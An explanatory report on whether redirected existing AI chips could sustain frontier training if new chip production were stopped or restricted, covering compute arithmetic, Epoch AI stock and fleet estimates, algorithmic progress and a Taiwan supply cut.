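# Whether redirected computing hardware could sustain AI training if new chips were restricted

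## How training uses chips and what a limit on new ones leaves in place

AI chips are processors built for the large amounts of parallel arithmetic that training and running AI models require. Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell series are the best known. Google designs its own chip, the TPU, and Amazon designs Trainium. The five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips by late 2025, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research organisation that estimates how much hardware the AI industry buys, owns and uses. Very few companies can make these chips. TSMC fabricates nearly all of the leading ones, mostly in Taiwan. Three firms supply most of the high-bandwidth memory in them, and one Dutch company, ASML, builds the most complex machines in TSMC's factories.

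A supply chain that narrow makes new chips a natural target for anyone who wants to slow AI down, or to slow down one country's AI. But a limit on new chips does nothing to the old ones. They keep working, and their owners could move them into training from whatever they do at present. How much training this redirected compute could carry, and for how long, settles a good deal of what a restriction could achieve. (Compute is the field's short word for computing capacity, or for the amount of calculation done with it.)

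### What a chip does in a training run

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers called parameters. During training, the chips process a batch of text split into tokens (words or pieces of words). The model predicts each next token, and the software adjusts every parameter slightly to improve the predictions. This repeats with new batches for weeks or months. Nearly all of the computation is matrix multiplication, which consists of simple additions and multiplications of decimal numbers. Each of these operations is a FLOP. The size of a training run is measured in total FLOP, and the speed of a chip in FLOP per second.

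A chip's usable speed depends on how fast its memory delivers data as well as how fast it does arithmetic. Austin, Douglas, Frostig and colleagues (2025), in *How to Scale Your Model*, warn that a chip rated at 500 trillion operations a second can easily end up doing a tenth of that if it spends its time moving parameters around in memory. Their chapter *All About Rooflines* gives figures for Nvidia's H100, which can do 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second on 16-bit numbers, while its memory delivers 3.35 × 10^12 bytes per second. The chip must therefore do about 300 operations on every byte it fetches to keep its arithmetic units busy. Training comfortably exceeds that ratio because each parameter, once fetched, is used for thousands of tokens in the batch.

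Memory also has to be large enough. *All About Transformer Inference*, another chapter of the same book, uses the example of LLaMA 2-13B, a Meta model with 13 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Training a model of that size might take 40 gigabytes for the parameters, 100 gigabytes for the running records the optimiser keeps on each parameter, and around 2.5 terabytes for intermediate results. Eight of Google's TPU v5e chips have about 128 gigabytes in total, which is too little for even the parameters and optimiser records.

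Many chips therefore have to share one model. Each chip can process different text, hold a slice of every matrix, or hold a few of the model's layers. *How to Parallelize a Transformer for Training* works out when communication becomes the bottleneck for each scheme. When two chips with the speed of a TPU v5e split one multiplication, each reads its own memory at about 820 billion bytes a second, but the link between them carries only 45 billion in the book's example. To keep both chips busy, the work must contain about 4,400 operations for every byte sent between them, compared with 240 for every byte a single chip reads from memory. Only matrices more than about 8,750 numbers wide along the split dimension meet that condition.

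This is why chipmakers sell fast proprietary links with their processors, and why a cluster (a group of chips linked closely enough to work on one training run) is more useful for training than the same chips in scattered buildings. An ordinary home connection of 100 megabits a second is about 3,600 times slower than the link in the example. Training over the internet therefore needs low-communication methods, in which separate groups of chips work independently for many steps and exchange results only occasionally.

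### Counting compute

A single formula covers the quantities:

compute = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Chips differ a great deal, so the first two terms need a common unit. Epoch AI uses the H100-equivalent, or H100e, which it calculates by dividing a chip's peak 8-bit operations per second by the H100's and multiplying by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million TPUv7s equal about 2.3 million H100e. If a chip doesn't support 8-bit arithmetic, Epoch AI uses its 16-bit speed instead. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) gives the H100's 8-bit speed as 1,979 trillion operations per second, or about 1.98 × 10^15.

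Utilisation is the share of that peak that a real run achieves, often 30 to 40 per cent. *How to Scale Your Model* puts the ceiling for an H100 at 80 to 85 per cent of the claimed figure. Real runs fall below that ceiling because chips wait for memory and for other chips, and because runs have to restart after failures.

Now take 100,000 H100e, running for 100 days at 30 per cent utilisation. A hundred days is 8.64 million seconds.

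100,000 × 1.98 × 10^15 × 0.3 × 8.64 × 10^6 ≈ 5 × 10^26 FLOP

That is close to Epoch AI's figure for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. Grok 4's training run is the largest in Epoch's summary of known runs. Companies seldom publish such numbers. If recent trends continue, the largest run of late 2026 should be several times bigger.

The calculation assumes that training runs at 30 per cent of the chips' peak 8-bit speed. Halving the precision roughly doubles the speed, so this is about 60 per cent of the 16-bit peak. A developer that trains with 16-bit numbers and reaches 30 per cent of the 16-bit peak would get half the total, about 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP. Estimates of what a stock of chips could do can therefore differ by about a factor of two, depending on the precision assumed.

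Fewer chips can supply the same compute by running for longer, so 50,000 H100e for 200 days match the 100-day example. According to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*, the length of frontier runs, meaning those among the largest of their time, has grown by about 1.4 times a year, but runs of more than a year are unlikely under current conditions. With a one-year limit, extending the 100-day example could multiply its compute by at most 3.65.

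### Pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference

Pretraining, the first phase of training, in which a model learns from a large body of data, depends the most on the connections between chips. In the usual method, all the chips must synchronize their parameters after every step before any of them can begin the next, so one slow connection or chip delays all the others. A company that wants to redirect hardware to pretraining needs chips that are already together in a cluster, or it must move and rewire them.

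Inference, or running a trained model, makes different demands from training and has two stages. The model first processes all the tokens in a user's prompt at once, and arithmetic speed is the limit, much as in training. It then writes the answer one token at a time. For each token the chip has to fetch the parameters again but does very little arithmetic with them, so memory bandwidth becomes the limit. Answering many users at once helps because each fetch then serves all of them. *How to Scale Your Model* estimates that a TPU v5e needs about 240 simultaneous requests for arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth to balance, which is hard to reach because every request also takes up memory. With LLaMA 2-13B, a single conversation of 8,192 tokens uses 6.7 gigabytes, so four take up more than the model's 26 gigabytes. Eight TPU v5e chips run out of memory at around sixteen such conversations.

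Inference, by contrast, requires no optimiser state and almost no stored intermediate results. Copies of the model also don't have to communicate with each other, so small groups of chips in different places can run inference well.

Reinforcement learning, which usually comes after pretraining, combines inference and training. The model produces many attempts at a problem, a program or another model scores them, and a training step then makes successful kinds of attempt more likely. Producing the attempts is inference, and it can run on scattered hardware if each site has enough memory for the whole model and receives updated parameters from time to time. The sites send back mostly text and scores, which are small amounts of data. The training step still needs a cluster. Hardware that is unsuitable for pretraining may therefore still help by producing attempts, which leaves a cluster free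 for the rest of the work.

The H100e measures peak arithmetic and leaves out memory and links, so two fleets with the same H100e total can differ considerably in usefulness, depending on the work. According to a November 2026 data insight listed in Epoch AI's *AI chips*, capacity for agentic inference (models working through long tasks with tools) grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold.

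### Three kinds of restriction

In the simplest case, factories stop making AI chips for anyone, and owners keep the chips they have already bought and can use them however they like. Capacity would keep rising for a while after the stop, because weeks or months can pass between a chip's delivery and the day a data centre switches it on. Epoch AI records a chip as sold when its vendor recognises the revenue, so its totals can include chips that are not yet running. The totals leave out finished chips that Nvidia and other vendors still have in stock, and whether vendors could deliver those to customers would depend on how the rule was written.

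A ban on sales to some buyers lets production continue and everyone else keep buying. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China in this way since October 2022. It tightened the rules in 2023, extended them in April 2025 to the H20, a chip that Nvidia made for the Chinese market, and partly loosened them later that year. The excluded buyers keep the chips they already have. They can also buy any weaker chips the rules still permit, use chips made at home, and rent chips in other countries unless the ban also covers renting. But they don't share in the growth, so they fall behind other buyers even if their own capacity never shrinks.

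A compute cap restricts use by forbidding training runs, or unmonitored groups of chips, above a stated size. It leaves all hardware, old and new, free for inference and for training below that size. Epoch AI notes that several governments already attach requirements to models above certain compute thresholds. Such requirements are much milder than a prohibition. The formula converts a limit on clusters into a limit on runs. A cluster of 1,000 H100e at 30 per cent utilisation produces about 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP in a full year, so a ban on larger clusters in effect caps single-cluster runs at that amount. Under a compute cap, redirected compute matters mainly as a means of evasion, either by gathering chips in secret or by training one model across many small groups of chips.

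### Two meanings of "sustain"

"Sustaining" AI training could mean that developers keep training models of the present size, or that frontier runs keep growing at their recent pace, which Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts at about fivefold a year since 2020. Existing chips may well be enough for one but not the other.

In number alone, existing chips are more than enough for a training run of the present size. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, the largest AI data centre that Epoch AI knows of, has an estimated 1.5 million H100e. If all of it worked on one run at 30 per cent utilisation, it would perform 5 × 10^26 FLOP in under a week.

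If a run starts at 100,000 H100e and grows fivefold each year, still at 100 days and 30 per cent, it needs 500,000 H100e after one year, 2.5 million after two and 12.5 million after three. The world's stock was a little over 15 million H100e in the earlier count from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*.

*How AI Chips Are Made*, by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), cites an Epoch AI analysis that attributes about 40 per cent of the growth in training compute so far to larger numbers of chips, 27 per cent to better chips and 33 per cent to longer runs. If production stopped, chips would stop improving once the newest models had reached their buyers. At fivefold growth a year, lengthening runs from 100 days to a full year would sustain the growth for only about ten months. The remaining source of growth is the number of chips, and with no new ones arriving,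 any chips added to a training run would have to be taken from some other use.

Even without a restriction, frontier developers are already increasing their share of the world's AI compute. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has been growing about 2.5 times a year, half the rate of frontier training. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* points out that OpenAI and Anthropic could expand faster than the world's total because others held most of it. Within a few years, it argues, the top companies may hold so much of the total that their growth depends on the pace of chip production. A restriction on new chips would make this happen sooner.

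### Where redirected compute could come from

The candidates are:

- chips that AI companies use to serve their own users;
- chips that large technology companies devote to advertising, recommendations and search;
- chips that cloud companies rent to other customers;
- clusters that belong to national laboratories, state-backed projects and ordinary businesses;
- older chips that frontier developers have moved on from, and chips that stand idle;
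- graphics cards and small clusters that volunteers or companies could pool over the internet.

Nobody outside the companies knows how much compute goes to each use. Epoch AI says it is "quite unclear" even how the largest owners' three main uses rank: renting compute out, supplying their own AI laboratories, and running their other products. Using a chip also does not necessarily mean being able to redirect it. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their compute from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google, which also run some of it themselves to sell access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. The developers earn money from that hardware but, according to Epoch AI, may have no operational control over it, in which case they could not switch it to research.

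## A worldwide stop to AI chip production

If every factory making AI chips stopped on the same day and none restarted, further AI training would depend on the installed stock (all the AI chips sold so far that still work) and on how much of it a single developer could bring together. Nobody has ordered such a stop, but the case is simple to reason about because there would be no smuggling, exempted buyers or rival suppliers to consider.

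### The size of the stock

Chip companies don't consistently say how many chips they sell, so Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* estimates the numbers mostly from revenue and prices. According to its *Methodology*, Epoch AI divides Nvidia's reported quarterly revenue from AI processors among chip models, mostly on the basis of Nvidia's remarks to investors, and then divides each model's revenue by an estimated price. For the second quarter of 2024, Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold about 649,000 H100s and H200s at roughly $25,000 each, or $16.2 billion in all, with a 90 per cent interval of 552,000 to 762,000 chips.

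Other designers' chips are harder to count. The number of Google's TPUs has to be inferred from the accounts of Broadcom, which supplies them, and from guesses about its profit margin. The count for Amazon's Trainium is the least certain. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records that a revision in January 2026 raised the estimated compute of all TPUs by 36 per cent, and that new disclosures from Amazon in March cut the count of Trainium2 chips from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million. Most of the uncertainty intervals extend a factor of about 1.5 above and below the central estimate.

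Subject to that margin, Epoch AI estimates that chips totaling about 20 million H100e had been sold by the end of 2025. If chips take three months to go from sale to operation, about 16 million H100e were in operation at that date, and if they take six months, about 12 million. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, reported an installation time of about three months in May 2025 and only weeks by the end of that year. With a delay of three to six months, working capacity would keep rising for that long after a stop, by between a quarter and two thirds in total.

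The stock is also very young. It tripled during 2025, so about 13 million of the 20 million H100e were less than a year old. Epoch AI's quarterly estimates for 2022 and 2023 add up to only about 1.6 million, or 8 per cent of the total, though they leave out Amazon, AMD and Huawei before 2024. Epoch AI doesn't subtract retired chips, and with so few old ones in the total this makes little difference today. (It would matter more with every year of a stop, since a chip's typical lifespan is probably three to six years.)

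Any total for 2026 is an extrapolation. Quarterly sales have been growing 2.5 times a year, which Epoch AI contrasts with roughly sixfold growth in 2023. If the current rate holds, sales in 2026 come to about 33 million H100e, and the stock reaches about 42 million at the end of September and 53 million at the end of December. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* provides a rough check. It reports that 8-bit compute grows 2.6 times a year, and multiplying the 16 million sold by September 2025 by that rate also gives about 42 million. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because both growth rates come from the same sales estimates.

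Quarterly sales are also uneven. Broadcom's TPU shipments doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100e, while Nvidia had recognised no revenue from its new Rubin chips by the end of July. Epoch AI sees some signs that growth is slowing, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect the gap between two generations of chips.

### Who holds it

Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the stock at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google has by far the most. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts its holdings at about 5 million H100e, a quarter of the world's total, including almost 4 million from its own TPUs. Chinese companies together own just over 5 per cent, excluding smuggled chips and those they rent abroad.

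Chip ownership is a poor guide to use. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* attributes a rented chip to the cloud company, so OpenAI and Anthropic hardly appear in it. Epoch AI's estimates of use are about 1.7 million H100e for OpenAI at the end of 2025, probably over 1 million for Anthropic, and 600,000 to 700,000 for xAI. The five developers with the most compute, which are these three and the laboratories inside Google and Meta, probably had less than half of the compute that was running.

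A worldwide stop to chip production would exhaust OpenAI's and Anthropic's room for expansion sooner. Together they probably had 15 to 20 per cent of the world's running compute at the end of 2025. In an illustration by Epoch AI, the two start at 20 per cent and quadruple their compute each year while the world's stock triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80 per cent within five. If the world's stock stayed fixed instead, the same growth from the same starting share would require every chip in the world after 14 months.

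### How long training could keep growing

That sum concerned everything a developer does with its chips. A single training run uses less, so it has further to grow. Take the whole stock at the end of 2025, run it for 100 days, and assume 30 per cent utilisation:

20,000,000 × 1.98 × 10^15 × 0.3 × 8.64 × 10^6 ≈ 10^29 FLOP

This is about 205 times Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 FLOP. If chip production stopped, developers could therefore keep training models at Grok 4's scale. The world's chips could in principle handle about 200 such runs at once, and start 200 more every 100 days until the hardware wore out.

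The full stock could support a training run 205 times the size of Grok 4's. If the largest run grows fivefold each year, it will reach that size in about 3.3 years (log 205 / log 5). With a tenth of the stock, the limit falls to 20.5 times Grok 4, and the largest run will reach it in about 1.9 years.

These periods start with Grok 4's release in July 2025, and the largest training runs have presumably grown since then. If training compute grows fivefold a year, the largest run would use 2.2 times as much compute as Grok 4 at the end of 2025 and about 11 times as much at the end of 2026. The years in the table are counted from the stop, assuming that training stayed on this trend until then.

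| Share of the stock in one run | Years of growth left, stop at end of 2025 (20 million H100e) | Years of growth left, stop at end of 2026 (about 53 million H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 2.8 (2.4 with 16-bit arithmetic) | 2.4 (2.0) |
| A quarter | 2.0 (1.5) | 1.6 (1.1) |
| A tenth | 1.4 (1.0) | 1.0 (0.6) |

The later stop leaves more chips but less time for training runs to keep growing. The largest run grows by a factor of about five each year and the stock of chips by about 2.6, so each year of normal production brings the run closer to the limit. Delaying the stop by a year postpones the date on which growth must end by only about seven months, which shortens the period of growth after the stop by about five months.

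The table also shows that the answer depends little on the exact number of chips. At fivefold growth, doubling the stock lets growth continue for five more months. An error of a factor of 1.5 in Epoch AI's count, which is typical of its intervals, moves the end of growth by three months. Using 16-bit instead of 8-bit arithmetic halves the compute, so growth ends five months earlier. The share that one developer can obtain matters most, since growth ends 17 months earlier with a tenth of the stock than with all of it.

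The growth rate is uncertain. Epoch AI's central figure is fivefold a year, with an interval of four- to sixfold. The original 3.3 years becomes 3.8 at fourfold growth and 3.0 at sixfold. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), by researchers at Georgetown University, Epoch AI and the Centre for the Governance of AI, reports growth of 4.1 times a year since 2010 for the most notable models, which also gives about 3.8 years.

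The starting point is the weaker part of the calculation, because nobody appears to have published a compute estimate for the closed models of 2026, and Epoch AI says its data on closed frontier models are limited after early 2025. If the largest run at the end of 2026 were still the size of Grok 4, the whole stock could support a run more than 500 times as large, and fivefold annual growth could continue for almost four years after the stop. If developers have increased training compute faster than the trend, growth could continue for less time than the table shows.

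### Why one run cannot use the whole stock

Nobody could carry out the training run in the table's top row, because pretraining needs a cluster and the chips are spread across many buildings. Colossus 2, the largest existing site, has an estimated 1.5 million H100e, less than 4 per cent of the stock of about 42 million in late 2026. In 100 days at 30 per cent utilisation, it would perform about 7.7 × 10^27 FLOP, or 15 times the compute used to train Grok 4. If the largest training run keeps growing fivefold a year, it will reach that size around March 2027. A developer limited to the largest existing site would therefore fall behind the trend within months, with or without a stop, unless it linked several sites or trained for longer.

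Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity in a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. That is about 3.3 times a year, still slower than fivefold. After a stop to chip production, a new record would require existing chips from elsewhere.

A ban on making chips would still allow new data centres, so a company could in principle build a very large one and fill it with used chips. Power would be the difficulty. According to Epoch AI, the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle, Indiana, has about 700,000 H100e, needs about 1.1 gigawatts and cost about $35 billion. At the same ratio, 10 million H100e at one site would need about 16 gigawatts, roughly three times the average consumption of New York City. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for power at a single site has been doubling every ten months. At that rate, growing from about one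 gigawatt to 16 would take over three years. By then, training on the fivefold trend would need more computing than even the whole stock of chips could supply.

The total supply of electricity is less of a problem. Existing chips already have power at their current sites, and switching them from inference to training there would add little to demand on the grid. A stop would also reduce competition for power, since the generators and substations now under construction would have no new chips to supply.

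The mixture of hardware is another problem. Nvidia chips account for over 60 per cent of the world's AI compute, and most of the rest comes from Google and Amazon, whose processors use different links and software. Performance also varies widely, even within one brand. In Epoch AI's conversion, an Nvidia A100, the leading chip of 2022, counts for about a third of an H100, and Google's TPU v5e for a fifth. Since the slowest chip limits the speed of pretraining, a developer would prefer a uniform group of recent chips to a larger assortment. The stock is young, which limits how much compute a developer would lose by leaving out older chips. By January 2026 a single recent model, the B300, made up most of the AI compute that Nvidia was selling.

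The last obstacle is that existing chips are already in use. *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, describes an acute shortage. Renting an H100, a chip from 2023, cost more in May 2026 than it had several years before, although newer chips do the same work more cheaply. Anthropic had tightened its limits on use at peak hours, and Google's chief executive called the company "supply constrained". A stop to production would make old chips even more expensive. The richest developers could outbid other users, and perhaps each other, but a training run that used a quarter of the world's AI compute would have to take it from its current users.

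For these reasons, the bottom row of the table is the most realistic. A tenth of the stock at the end of 2025 was 2 million H100e, slightly more than OpenAI's entire estimated fleet. A developer that used its entire fleet for a single training run could therefore sustain fivefold growth for a little over a year after a stop.

### Whether better algorithms could replace new chips

Developers can also make progress on fixed hardware by finding methods that need fewer FLOP for the same result. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) estimates from more than 200 evaluations of language models between 2012 and 2023 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with an interval of roughly five to 14 months. Halving every eight months is a 2.8-fold gain in efficiency a year, and the ends of the interval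 correspond to annual gains of 5.3-fold and 1.8-fold.

The 2.8-fold yearly gain from software would not offset the lost growth in training compute, because it was already occurring while compute grew fivefold a year. Together, the two multiplied what the largest run could achieve by about 14 a year (5 × 2.8). Once there was no more hardware to add, only the software gain would remain, which on a logarithmic scale is about two fifths of the old pace. To keep that pace on fixed hardware, researchers would have to find software improvements worth a factor of 14 every year.

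The cost of running models has fallen much faster. According to Epoch AI, the price of inference at a fixed level of performance has fallen by 9 to 900 times a year, depending on the level. These declines reflect cheaper hardware, competition between sellers and smaller models, as well as better methods. They are good evidence that a stop wouldn't prevent today's abilities from becoming cheap, but much weaker evidence of how efficiently a developer could train a model better than any existing one.

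A more serious doubt is where the efficiency gains came from. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) tried to account for an estimated 22,000-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency between 2012 and 2023. They removed important innovations from small models and measured how much efficiency was lost. These innovations explained a factor of less than ten. A survey of the literature suggested that the innovations they had not tested would contribute another factor of less than ten, for a combined gain of less than 100-fold.

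Scale explains most of the rest. The researchers trained LSTMs and Transformers of different sizes. The LSTM is an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time. The Transformer, which replaced it, processes all the tokens in a passage together. The Transformer's advantage grew with the amount of compute. Such an improvement helps little in a small training run and a great deal in a large one, so part of what looks like progress in algorithms appeared only because developers kept using more compute. When Gundlach and colleagues included these effects, they could account for a factor of 6,930, and the change from LSTM to Transformer made up most of it.

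Over 11 years, a 22,000-fold gain works out to about 2.5-fold a year, while a 100-fold gain is only about 1.5-fold a year. If a stop to chip production fixed the supply of hardware and left developers with only the improvements that work equally well at every size, software progress would be slow.

That conclusion is too strong. A stop would freeze compute at a very high level. Frontier developers would keep the full advantage that the Transformer has at the present scale, and they would already have enough compute to benefit immediately from a new design with a similar advantage at scale. They would lose only the extra gain that existing methods yield as runs get bigger. The 1.5-fold figure is better read as a pessimistic case. It also comes from a period that ended before developers began to put large amounts of compute into reinforcement learning, where the same pattern may not hold.

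Researchers would also need chips for the experiments that lead to new methods. After a stop, a laboratory could no longer enlarge its experiments and its main training run together, because every chip given to one would be taken from the other. Epoch AI expects no sudden "wall" even if frontier developers' compute stops growing so fast, since companies can keep doing research and training new models with a fixed amount. This seems right, but progress could still slow to well under half its former speed.

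### Whether a stop would act in time

A sceptical argument about chip production policy in general is also relevant to a worldwide stop. Factories take years to build. If AI systems that transform the economy or the balance of power arrive within two or three years, developers will train them on chips that already exist or that existing factories will make, so any production policy will come too late. If such systems arrive in the 2030s or later, other countries will have had time to build their own chip industries. Sceptics conclude that in either case it matters little who makes the chips, and more depends on who puts AI to good use.

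The premise about factories is sound. CNAS reports that a new chip factory takes two to four years to build, and sometimes longer. TSMC and the large memory makers invested less in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022, which was a major cause of the 2026 shortage. The head of SK Hynix, a memory company, has said the shortage could last until 2030.

One reply is that the choice between "soon" and "much later" leaves out the years in between, which hold a good part of the probability in many forecasts. Another is that policies work at different speeds. Export controls on chipmaking equipment may take about five years to affect a country's AI models, because the equipment must first be installed in a factory and then used to make chips. Controls on finished chips can have an effect in about two years. Defenders of the controls add that owning chips is hard to separate from benefiting from AI, because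 whoever has more chips can train better models and run more copies of them.

A stop to production would work faster than any of these policies, because most of the stock at any moment is so new. Had production gone on at recent growth rates after the end of 2026, the stock would rise from 53 million H100e to about 136 million a year later and to roughly 340 million after two years. With a stop, it would stay at 53 million. The world would have about two fifths of the compute it would otherwise have had after one year, and less than a sixth after two. (Growth might well slow down anyway, given how long factories take, and then the difference would be smaller.)

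A stop would affect the largest training run later than everything else, because its developer could move chips to it from other uses. A sceptic who expects decisive AI systems within about a year can therefore still argue that a stop would not affect the runs that matter. It would immediately affect the rest of the industry, including the experiments, reinforcement learning and inference that surround such a run. Someone who expects those systems in three to five years has more reason to care about a stop, because by then it would limit the largest run too.

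The effects of a temporary stop could outlast it. AI now accounts for most of the demand for working memory chips, according to CNAS, and past slumps have reduced the number of significant memory makers from over 20 in the 1990s to three. Companies that lost their largest customers would probably cancel new factories, so production would resume with less capacity than the industry would otherwise have built.

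### A supply cut in Taiwan

A blockade, war or earthquake that closed the factories in Taiwan would be the closest thing to a worldwide stop that could happen without anyone's agreement. TSMC makes roughly 90 per cent of the world's most advanced chips. Some production would continue elsewhere, and the disruption would affect far more than AI.

Most of what is known about such a cut concerns its economic cost. *Strengthening the Global Semiconductor Supply Chain in an Uncertain Era* (2021), by Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association, an American trade body, estimated that losing Taiwan's contract chipmakers for a year would cost electronic device makers about $490 billion in revenue. If the loss were permanent, replacing the capacity elsewhere would take at least three years and $350 billion. The study covered chips for phones, cars and computers, and it predates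 the AI boom. It doesn't estimate how much AI compute would be lost, and its estimate of rebuilding costs is probably out of date.

More recent facts in the CNAS report give a rough picture. TSMC's first factory in Arizona already makes chips with a 4-nanometre process and could continue. Nvidia's Rubin and Google's TPUv7 need the newer 3-nanometre process, where capacity is tightest. TSMC plans five more factories in Arizona as part of a $165 billion investment, but customers have already booked all the output of the fourth, which is not yet under construction. Nearly every major AI chip also goes through a TSMC packaging process that joins the processor to its memory, so factories elsewhere would need a substitute for that step to deliver finished AI chips.

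AI companies have increased their supply of the most advanced chips by outbidding smartphone makers and other industries, which have traditionally used far more of that production than AI has. They could outbid them again for the output of the remaining factories, unless governments reserved it for cars, hospitals or weapons. Nobody knows how much they would gain.

The time needed to rebuild chip factories is the more useful number. Rebuilding would take at least three years, or two to four for a single factory according to CNAS. If production stopped at the end of 2026, a developer with a tenth or even a quarter of the existing chips could not keep its largest training run growing fivefold a year for that long. Training would continue throughout at a scale that seems enormous by 2025 standards. But unless some companies handed most of their chips to others, growth in frontier runs would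 end a year or more before replacement factories could supply enough new chips to revive it.

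## AI companies moving their own chips from serving users to training

An AI company can most easily redirect the hardware it already runs. OpenAI would need other people's chips to use a quarter of the world's stock, but it can largely decide for itself how many of its own chips serve ChatGPT users and how many train the next model. How much training compute it could gain depends on the size of its fleet and what those chips are doing now.

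### The five largest developers' fleets

The figures below come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) and cover all the compute each developer used for research, training and inference at the end of 2025.

| Developer | H100e (median) | 90 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000 to 2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000 to 2,549,000 |
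| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000 to 1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000 to 1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000 to 700,000 |

OpenAI has disclosed that its data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025, up from 0.6 a year earlier. To convert power into chips, Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI bought a similar mix of chips each year to the one Nvidia was selling. An H100, with its share of the surrounding equipment, draws about 1,450 watts. A GB200, from the newer Blackwell series, draws about 2,090 watts and counts as 2.53 H100e, so a gigawatt of GB200s provides roughly 1.8 times as much compute. A second calculation, based on OpenAI's reported cloud bill of $16.3 billion, gives 1.64 million H100e, close to the first result. The main risk is that the 1.9 gigawatts include cooling and other overheads. Epoch AI puts the chance of that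 at 10 per cent, in which case the total would be just over a million H100e.

The estimate for Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is based on a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts of power. That is about three quarters of OpenAI's power, but Anthropic's cloud bill for the year was only 42 per cent of OpenAI's. This may be because Anthropic expanded late in the year or paid less for its chips, many of which Amazon and Google designed themselves. The intervals for Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs are wide because Epoch AI had to guess how much of the parent company's hardware each lab gets. SpaceXAI's interval is the narrowest because most of its chips are at two sites near Memphis that the company has described in detail.

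### Inference, experiments and final runs

Only part of a developer's research compute goes into the run that produces a released model. Developers also test ideas at smaller scales, generate artificial training data and train models they never release. Denain and Wu (2026) estimate in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that final runs made up 9.6 per cent of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024.

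That share comes from an earlier estimate by Epoch AI. According to press reports, OpenAI spent $3 billion on training compute and $1.8 billion on inference in 2024, and booked another $1 billion for research compute as part of a cost spread over several years. Epoch AI assumed the spread was two years, which raises the research item to $2 billion and the R&D total to $5 billion. It estimated that the final training runs of released models cost about half a billion dollars in total, probably most of it for GPT-4.5. The shares are approximate because the press reports draw on documents OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, which included projections for the last quarter. Denain and Wu found a similar pattern at two much smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax (22.6 per cent) and Z.ai (12.3 per cent).

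In 2025 OpenAI divided its compute roughly evenly between R&D and inference. If final training runs again took a tenth of the R&D half, they used about a twentieth of OpenAI's total compute that year.

A yearly average understates how much of a company's fleet a training run uses while it is running. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, starting around May 2024. OpenAI's fleet grew from 103,000 to 386,000 H100 equivalents that year, so it had perhaps 200,000 mid-year, and training GPT-4.5 used between a fifth and a half of them. OpenAI then used the cluster for other work. Its next large model, GPT-5, took less training compute than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI, while the fleet more than quadrupled in 2025. By the end of 2025, OpenAI therefore had much more room for a large training run than it had in 2024.

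### OpenAI's whole fleet on one run

Suppose OpenAI had put everything it had at the end of 2025 into one run for 100 days at 30 per cent utilisation:

1,743,000 × 1.98 × 10^15 × 0.3 × 8.64 × 10^6 ≈ 9 × 10^27 FLOP

This is about 18 times the estimate for Grok 4, or nine times with 16-bit arithmetic. A run of Grok 4's size needs 100,000 H100e for those 100 days, less than 6 per cent of the fleet, so OpenAI could keep training at that scale without turning away any users. Sustaining growth is harder, because on the fivefold trend the largest run would have needed all of OpenAI's chips a little over 15 months after a stop at the end of 2025.

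Moving all the compute that serves users, which is half the company's total, to research would double research compute, but the company could do this only once. At fivefold growth a year, the doubling would cover only about five months of growth.

It would also be very expensive. OpenAI owes rent on its chips whether or not they earn anything. Its president, Greg Brockman, has testified that it would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, which comes to almost $14 billion per 100 days. For Anthropic both sides of the account are known roughly. Its revenue was running at $30 billion a year in April 2026, and it planned to spend about $6 billion on compute in the second quarter. Had it closed its service for 100 days that spring, it would have lost about $8 billion in revenue and still owed $6 billion or $7 billion for the chips. Some customers would have gone to competitors for good. (In a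 real shortage the competitors might not have had the chips to serve them, which would soften that loss.)

OpenAI and Anthropic may also be unable to redirect the chips that cloud companies use to sell access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Epoch AI estimates that including or excluding these chips changes its figures by 10 to 25 per cent. It already excludes the chips Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models. OpenAI has received no share of the revenue from that Microsoft service since a renegotiation in April 2026.

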